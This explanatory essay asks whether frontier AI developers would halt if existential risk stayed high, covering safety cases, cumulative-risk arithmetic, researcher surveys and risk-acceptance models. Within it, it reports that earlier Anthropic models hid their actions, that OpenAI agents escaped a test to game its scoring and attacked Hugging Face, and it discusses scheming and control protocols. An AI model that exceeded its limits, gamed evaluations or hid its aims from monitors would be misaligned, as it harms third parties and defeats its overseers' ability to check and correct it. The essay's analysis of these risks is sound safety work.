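# Would Frontier AI Developers Halt if the Estimated Existential Risk Stayed High?

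## What it would mean for an AI company to halt

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some of their leaders say that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep making it more powerful. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes this tension. Some leaders also say they would stop if they could not make the technology safe.

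Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in January 2026 of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". That condition is fairly narrow, because Anthropic could think the present risk very high, still believe that safe AI is possible with more work, and carry on without breaking Amodei's word.

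Slowing, pausing, delaying and stopping are different acts with very different costs, and a promise to do one is easily mistaken for a promise to do another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable". In the same interview he said he would be happy to tell investors "I'm sorry" and decide against their financial interest, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. A few days later he wrote on X that by "slowing" he did not mean "stopping", according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026).

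### Risks, thresholds and safety cases

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a future in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently make all the important decisions. Altman's 10% concerns extinction and is a cumulative risk, meaning the total chance over a whole period rather than in one year or from one model.

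A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Such policies can set risk thresholds or capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a probability of harm above which an activity is unacceptable, such as Altman's 10%. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first such policies, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

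Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates because they can test what a model does, whereas they can only estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. But a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low, if the safeguards hold. A model can also pose a high risk without crossing any threshold, if the danger comes from an ability that the thresholds don't cover.

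A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recounts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI and sorted the possible arguments into four categories. The simplest is total inability. If skilled testers with plenty of time try and fail to get useful help with a weapon from a model, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause that particular catastrophe. As models improve, this argument stops working, and the developer must instead show that a model capable of causing harm will not cause it. In 2024 it was still largely unclear what such a case would look like for a frontier model.

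### A ladder of restraint

The things a company might do when it is worried fall into four steps, from the cheapest to the most costly.

1. Withheld release: the company finishes a model and keeps it from customers.
2. Delayed run: the company postpones the training of one model and continues its other research.
3. Full pause: the company stops all work that raises capability, until a date it has set in advance.
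4. Halt: the company stops all that work with no restart date, and resumes only after it has met a safety condition.

Only the last of these counts as a halt. Withholding a release or postponing a training run just delays it. A full pause is much more drastic, but it ends on a set date, whether or not anything has become safer by then.

OpenAI withheld a release on 28 September 2026, when it stopped the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers then cannot misuse the model, but the model exists. Its developer can still use it internally, including for work on its successor. Thieves can still try to copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. In Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), a post about pausing, stolen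 weights are a lasting worry, because later techniques could make an already stolen model more dangerous. (Karnofsky disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

An example of a delayed run is Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to move its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, no specific incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026)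 pointed out that the delay applies only to pretraining and that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues.

A new training run is only one source of progress. Developers also get more out of an existing model with better fine-tuning, new tools and new ways of prompting it. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried about a legal ban on large training runs that didn't restrict work on algorithms and hardware. Improvements would accumulate during the ban, and when it ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. A single company's delay is far smaller, but the same mechanism could cancel out part of the time it gains.

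Karnofsky described a full worldwide pause, which he would have favored if everyone had shared his views. It would have covered all general enhancement of AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art, the algorithmic research that contributes to it, and the building of more hardware for large training runs. A single company can stop its own work on the first two, but it has little control over the third, since chipmakers will sell to someone else. Karnofsky would have allowed narrower work, such as making models harder to trick or improving search, and he conceded that nobody could draw the line perfectly. A company that announced a full pause would face the same difficulty, since a technique that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful.

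His version was also a halt, because it would end when a condition was met rather than on a set date. Work would resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would stop again before anyone went past that point. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades paused or moving in small steps between pauses. No company could tell its investors how long such a halt would last, which is a large part of why it is so much harder than a delay.

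Real decisions do not always fit one step exactly. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models until it could present a safety argument, according to OKdiario's report on the Fortune interview. This pause had the same condition for restarting as a halt, but it covered only part of the company's work. So for any announcement, it helps to check separately how much work has stopped and what will allow it to resume.

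### If-then commitments

Most company promises about stopping take the form of what Karnofsky, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, called if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them.

In the weapons example, Karnofsky first defined the "tripwire", his word for the capability threshold. An AI model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He had in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with.

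The next step is to find out whether a model is near the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and a control group only the public internet and textbooks, then see who succeeds in making the weapon. Nobody can run this experiment because it could produce a real weapon. Researchers can instead test novices on a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is close, so a careful company acts while the model is still some way from the tripwire.

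The company may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can provide neither safeguard, it should not release or even store such a model. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this likely means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

The appeal of a conditional pause is as much political as technical. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign alongside people who never expect them, since the second group thinks the condition will never be met. In his 2023 post, Karnofsky argued that far more people would accept conditional pausing than an immediate pause. He acknowledged that tests can never fully rule out a dangerous ability, and he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing toward large commercial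 opportunities. He also described an exit clause that lets a company drop its commitment when a competitor that has made none is close to building a more capable model.

Under this scheme, the company continues by default and halts only if it reaches the tripwire before its safeguards are ready. Once the listed safeguards are in place, it has kept its promise, even if it or everyone else still believes the overall risk is high.

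### What if nobody can show that the system is safe?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed that gap on 23 January 2025 in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025). He focused on AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually every task a person can do at a computer. A high-assurance safety case is one strong enough to show that the existential risk is very low, and he suggested under 0.25% over a company's lifetime as a possible standard.

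For systems that powerful, the developer must show that even the most capable states could not steal the weights, and that people inside the company could not use the AI to seize power. It must also rule out scheming, in which an AI behaves well under observation while pursuing aims its developers do not share. A scheming AI would try to pass the tests, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a bridge or a reactor.

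Greenblatt also pointed out that a system can be probably safe without being demonstrably safe. Even if there is an 80% chance that scheming never arises, the developer may be unable to tell the harmless cases from the worrying ones, and would then have to act on a 20% chance of trouble in all of them. Making an argument that outsiders can audit is even harder than convincing one well-informed expert.

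So a company may fail to make a high-assurance safety case even though its system is harmless. Greenblatt therefore asked separately what companies would do if they could not make such a case and what they would do if the risk looked high. For the second question, he considered a company that believes it is imposing a 5% existential risk every year, and then one whose leaders put the risk above 50%. He expected a halt to be unlikely except at the very high end. He counted all the risk from the company's own activities, including harm that a competitor would have caused anyway. Counting only marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds to what would exist anyway because of other developers, can make the same conduct look far less dangerous. A company that reasons this way could continue while the total risk stayed very high.

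### Would they, should they, and at what level?

Discussions of a halt often run together three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Predicting whether companies would halt means weighing what they have promised, what they stand to lose and what they have done so far.

Whether developers should halt is a question of ethics and strategy, and someone can expect no halt and also not want one. Greenblatt roughly holds this position on the more careful companies. He thought that a developer notably more responsible than its competitors should often continue, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from everyone else's. Karnofsky wanted a global pause in principle but was unsure whether a partial one would do good or harm. When Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable", he makes two claims that need separate evidence. If a stop is infeasible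 because competitors would carry on, an agreement among them might make it feasible, but it wouldn't make a stop desirable.

The remaining question is what level of risk should trigger a halt. Altman's statement treats 10% by the end of the decade as too high, but doesn't specify whether 2% would be acceptable or who makes the estimate. Greenblatt expected people with different starting assumptions to reach very different estimates from the same evidence, so he specified that he meant the estimates of safety researchers who are well regarded by companies and governments. A company that relies on its own staff's estimate could sincerely keep to a strict limit and never halt, even if outside experts looking at the same models thought it had passed that limit long ago.

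## Estimating the cumulative risk

A yearly risk that sounds tolerable can add up to a very large one over the life of a company. If the chance of catastrophe is p in each year, the chance of avoiding it for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Greenblatt's 5% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 77% over five years and 60% over ten, so the cumulative risk is about 23% and 40% respectively. Adding the ten annual risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a catastrophe in the eighth year even when one has already happened in the third.

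The formula can also convert a limit on cumulative risk into an annual limit. A limit of 0.25% over ten years allows a risk of about 0.025% a year, which is 200 times lower than 5%.

| Risk each year | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.025% | 0.12% | 0.25% |

The same calculation works for models instead of years. A developer that releases four models a year for ten years, each with a 0.25% chance of causing a catastrophe, runs a total risk of about 9.5%. The risk allowed in a safety case for one model therefore has to be far below the limit for the whole company.

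### When the yearly risk is not constant

The formula holds only if the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, so that surviving one year gives no information about the next. Neither assumption fits AI well.

Suppose the risk is 0.01% in the first year but doubles every year as models improve. The total over ten years is then about 10%, and roughly half of that falls in the tenth year. Anyone who assumed the risk stayed at its first-year level would estimate a total of 0.1%.

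The yearly risks are not independent, because nobody knows how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose there is an even chance that control is easy, with no yearly risk, or hard, with a yearly risk of 10%. The risk in the first year is 5%, as in Greenblatt's example, but the total over ten years is about 33%, rather than the 40% it would be if the years were independent. Each safe year is some evidence that control is easy. After ten safe years, the chance that it is hard has fallen from 50% to about 26%.

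The danger might also come mostly from a single event, such as the first training of a system that can outwit its developers. If that event has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the cumulative risk from it is 5% whether the period is five years or fifty. So an estimate is hard to use without a time period and some idea of when the danger arises.

### Personal estimates

Nobody can measure these probabilities the way an insurer measures car accidents, so the available figures are judgements.

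Amodei's best-known estimate is a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He gave it in an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The estimate combines failures of the model itself with harm from people, organizations and nation states, and he gave no time frame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk, who heads xAI, at 10% to 30%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. It also warns that some people on such lists use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean permanent disempowerment.

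The chief executives' latest statements are harder to use as estimates. Altman described a 10% risk by the end of the decade as one he would not accept. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he did not say how small in that passage.

Some of their employees have been more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. If the risk were constant, that would be about 1% a year. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Both figures come from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, as reported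 in Czech in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano avoided giving a number. He sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

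These figures show at least that some people close to the work think the risk is high. They are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks, because people with strong views are more likely to announce them.

### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 20,000 were invited, and 15% took part.

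The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two other versions. One named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the other added "within the next 100 years". Each respondent got one version at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for two of the versions and 10% for the remaining one.

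AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the team invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

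The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them change their answers. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The response rate also fell between the two rounds, so the later sample may differ in ways nobody has measured. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues.

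Respondents also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Since the main question had no deadline, its answers cannot be used directly in the yearly formula. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the rate that Hubinger's estimate implies.

### Does the wording inflate the answers?

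In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He argued that the survey's questions about extinction promote the idea that AI threatens to cause it, and that some questions required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how humanity would die out. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

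AI Impacts has good evidence that worried people were not overrepresented in its sample. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

That last result is less helpful against Dietterich's objection. If people who have barely considered a subject give the same number as people who have studied it, the number may come from how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as 1-in-X odds. The answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who believes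 the risk is 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which way of asking gives better estimates.

The result can change considerably with the sample. Kestin and Soares put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range. These people had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and they had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

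AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough and concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for actual extinction. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but they help little in choosing between a risk of 3% and one of 20%.

Researchers who give a high estimate also do not necessarily want a halt. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about a slower global pace of development over the next five years, and the same share chose a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that opinion has moved.

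### How Anthropic rates its own models

Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives its headline ratings in words, not numbers.

In a February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here meant harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report left out cases in which people deliberately cause the harm, which Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% included.

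In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic again called the risk "very low" but added that it was higher than before. Its staff had seen the model show a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively tried to hide what they were doing. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

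Anthropic also rates the risk from AI that automates research and development, and called it "very low" in February. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. METR found significant problems with the rigor of the argument but did not claim that the risk was high.

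By August the rating for automated research was "low", and Anthropic was less confident in it than in earlier ratings. According to a report on the investor site Webull, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic had already acknowledged in the system cards it published with two models that ruling out one of its capability thresholds was getting harder and more subjective.

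### How "low" and "10%" can both be sincere

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that the risk from today's models is low. These statements are compatible because Anthropic's rating covers particular dangers from its existing models under its present safeguards, while Hubinger's forecast covers ten years of future systems from every developer, including some far more capable than today's. He wrote that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one.

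The doubling example has the same structure. The risk is 0.01% in the first year, which anyone might honestly call very low, but the cumulative risk over the decade is about 10%. A developer would stay under the limit of 0.025% a year for two years and exceed it in the third.

But the two statements can't stay compatible indefinitely. If the danger is approaching, the ratings have to rise. A company that still called the risk "low" in 2034, while its staff still expected a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, would be contradicting itself. Anthropic's ratings did rise during 2026, which counts in the ratings' favor. The saturation of its tests is a worse sign, because the company may be losing its ability to detect an increase in risk when it matters most.

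### How much of the risk belongs to one company?

To compare an estimate with a limit, someone has to decide how much of the risk to assign to each developer. There are three common ways to do it. Suppose there are four developers, and each one's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The simplest method is to count the risk each company imposes, which is 5%. Greenblatt used this method and gave companies no credit for reducing risk elsewhere. He compared developers whose systems would each have caused the same disaster to three people who shoot a victim at the same moment and are each guilty of murder.

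A company's marginal risk depends on whether the systems would fail together. If the four systems fail independently, the total risk is 18.5% with all four developers and 14.3% with three, so each developer adds about four percentage points. But if all four systems share a flaw that would make them fail in the same circumstances, the total is 5% with three developers or four. Each company could then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while humanity faced a 5% chance of catastrophe. Developers use broadly similar methods, so some shared flaws are likely.

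Marginal risk can be negative. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was founded on the theory that its existence could lower the overall risk. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic likewise stressed that the overall risk depends on several developers, whereas its earlier policy had dealt with the absolute risk from its own models. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and the company's leaders have an obvious reason to imagine that world as worse.

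Greenblatt preferred a single risk budget for the whole industry, similar to a cap on pollution that companies divide among themselves. If each company has its own limit of 0.25%, the total risk grows with the number of companies, and four could together impose about 1%. If 0.25% is instead the limit for the industry, a company that makes up a quarter of it gets 0.0625%, or about 0.006% a year for ten years. A company could adopt this rule alone by guessing its share. It would have to decide whether to measure that share by computing power, revenue or something else, and reduce its allowance whenever a new competitor appeared.

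### Why low risk is hard to demonstrate

A developer that claims a very low risk has to support the claim, whichever of these methods it uses. In January 2025, Greenblatt thought frontier developers had less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if they built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts.

One obstacle is theft. He argued that such a case would very likely require security level 5, as defined in a RAND report on protecting model weights, which can withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. He did not expect any company to reach it in four years, at least not without crippling its productivity. A theft would not itself be an existential catastrophe, but he thought it could raise the risk of one enough that the probability of theft had to stay fairly low. He also considered a more modest standard, in which stealing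 a model is merely slower and more expensive than training one, and concluded that even this probably requires level 5.

The other main obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt imagined a favorable case in which the AI's design made hidden aims less likely, experiments on deliberately misaligned models were reassuring, and the AI itself behaved well. He gave this case about a 15% chance. Even then, he could see himself lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming only to around 3%.

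Lowering the estimate from 3% to 0.25% takes strong new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A probability of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399, so the odds must fall by a factor of a little over 12. Greenblatt put the requirement at 13 to 1, which means the developer needs evidence about 13 times more likely to appear if the system is safe than if it is scheming.

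If every safe system passes a test, the test must catch at least 12 out of 13 scheming systems to supply that much evidence, even though a scheming system will be trying to pass. The task is much harder if the initial chance of scheming is 20%, because the evidence then has to be about 100 times likelier to come from a safe system than from a scheming one.

A developer can instead try to show that monitoring and restrictions would stop even a scheming AI from doing much damage, an approach researchers call control. Greenblatt thought there was a 40% chance that using control to reduce risk tenfold would be infeasible at a competitive cost, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction would be. A tenfold reduction from 3% would bring the risk to about 0.3%, slightly above the target.

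He also estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, AI might add the equivalent of six years of safety research before the dangerous systems arrived. But five of those years would come from AI systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own, since a scheming AI could sabotage the research.

Events since then have made his favorable scenario look less likely. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SMARTmania's summary of an outside investigation, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to beat it. A developer can no longer point to a clean record of behavior, although the attack does not prove that the agents had hidden long-term aims.

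### The reply that risk depends on conduct

Amodei argued in his November 2026 essay that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He called it a mistake to think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, but accepted that no choice can bring the risk to zero.

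He is right that p in the formula can change. A 5% yearly risk would fall if developers found and used better safeguards, and it would add up to 40% over ten years if nothing improved. But someone who gives a surveyor a reassuring figure, such as 5%, may already be assuming that governments will step in or that companies will stop in time. The same person might give a much higher figure for a future in which everyone carried on, which is why Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume "largely unimpeded" development.

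Good choices could make the risk very small, but companies may not be making them. Anthropic controls its own training and safeguards but not its competitors', and Hubinger's doubts about a plan for superintelligence concern a problem that Anthropic itself is trying to solve. A company deciding whether to halt needs to estimate both the risk if it continues as planned and the risk if it stops. Respondents to the AI Impacts questions give a single probability that mixes the two.

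## Setting a limit on the risk that an impartial observer might accept

Two people can agree that AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and still disagree about whether anyone should take that risk. A company's leaders are poor judges of this because they would receive an unusually large share of the benefits, while everyone would share the danger. A fairer test is whether an impartial observer would accept the risk, someone who has no stake in any company and counts everyone's interests equally.

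That observer would balance the risk from advanced AI against the harm of delaying it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, some of these people would die only because it arrived late. The observer has to weigh their deaths against those of the people AI might kill, the generations who would then never exist, and the possible loss of humanity's control over its own future. The observer also has to consider that almost nobody has consented to the gamble.

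### Where 0.25% comes from

Greenblatt's standard for a high-assurance safety case was a risk below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. He guessed that at this level, it would be at least roughly acceptable under most people's moral views for a developer under no direct outside pressure to go ahead without delaying to lower the risk further. He was also sympathetic to a higher limit, such as 1%.

He gave three numbers but no formula. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and so do about 0.2% of people under 50 in rich countries. He thought an AI catastrophe would probably kill a bit less than half of humanity in expectation, presumably because an AI that took control might leave many people alive.

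These numbers are enough for a simple calculation. Assume that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only the people alive today. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.7% of them. What it gains is the reduction in risk multiplied by the share of people a catastrophe would kill, which is about half. The cost and the gain are equal when:

reduction in risk = 0.7% ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 percentage points

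A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk from 5% to 3%, but not if it lowers it only to 4%. If only deaths under 50 count, the break-even reduction is 0.2% ÷ 0.5, or 0.4 percentage points.

This produces a limit because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose the remaining risk is 1%. Even if another year of work made AI perfectly safe, the delay would save 0.5% of humanity in expectation and lose 0.7%. So when the risk is below 1.4%, no year-long delay can save more present lives than it loses. A one-month delay still might, because it loses only about 0.06% of humanity and so has to lower the risk by more than about 0.12 points.

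The break-even moves with the assumptions:

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Catastrophe kills everyone | Kills half | Kills a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths (0.7%) | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Half of all deaths (0.35%) | 0.35 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Deaths under 50, rich countries (0.2%) | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

The top row is generous to AI, since new medicines need trials and factories, and people would still die in accidents. It also counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child, which makes sense if AI could soon restore the old to health and give both centuries to live. If AI brought only ordinary medical progress, the 90-year-old would lose much less than the child by missing it, and the bottom row would be closer to the truth.

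But the bottom row isn't impartial either, because it describes the interests of younger people in rich countries. Greenblatt said he gave extra weight to the views of people in those countries because they hold more power. More people die young in poor countries, so an observer who counted everyone equally would get a somewhat higher number than 0.4.

Both basic break-even figures, 1.4% and 0.4%, are above 0.25%. Deaths among people now alive can't explain a limit that low, unless AI would prevent far fewer of them than the calculation assumes. The other items on Greenblatt's list must explain the rest, chiefly human control of the future and the disruption AI would cause.

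### Now or never

Greenblatt's limit concerns whether to wait. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead studied society's choice between taking the risk and permanently doing without advanced AI.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so he set this value at six. At a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10 and society should run the AI, but at 2% the ratio falls to 5 and society should leave it off.

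How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, until people were 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Extra wealth soon adds little, while staying alive becomes more valuable, so society would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it would stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

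Jones admitted that he had made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. To avoid relying on them, he used a second model to calculate the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

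| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Wealth has little effect on the acceptable risk once γ reaches 2. Going from very fast growth to infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Halving the death rate raises it from 4.9% to 29%, because this offers the same kind of benefit as a lower risk of extinction. Both reduce a person's chance of dying, and neither loses its value as people get richer.

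Bostrom's simplest model relies entirely on longer lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and about 1,400 years with it, which is how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

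This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure would be 33%.

These percentages mark the point at which the gamble becomes worse than never building advanced AI. A developer can't use any of them as a safety limit, because it can usually wait and make the system safer. A patient who would accept a 29% chance of dying in an operation rather than go without it would still wait if a better surgeon were free next month. Jones wrote that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further, and that his calculations apply only then.

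He also noted that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is much worse. An observer who agrees with them would accept less risk than his table allows.

### Now or later

Most of Bostrom's paper does deal with waiting. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and proposes a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Surgical methods may improve if the patient waits, but the disease may kill first. In his basic timing model, people face a constant chance of death until superintelligence arrives, and safety research lowers the risk of launching it by a fixed fraction every year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, among others:

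| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk starts at 1%, launching at once is the best choice in nearly every case in the model. This fits well with Greenblatt's sympathy for a 1% limit, although the two men started with very different attitudes to delay.

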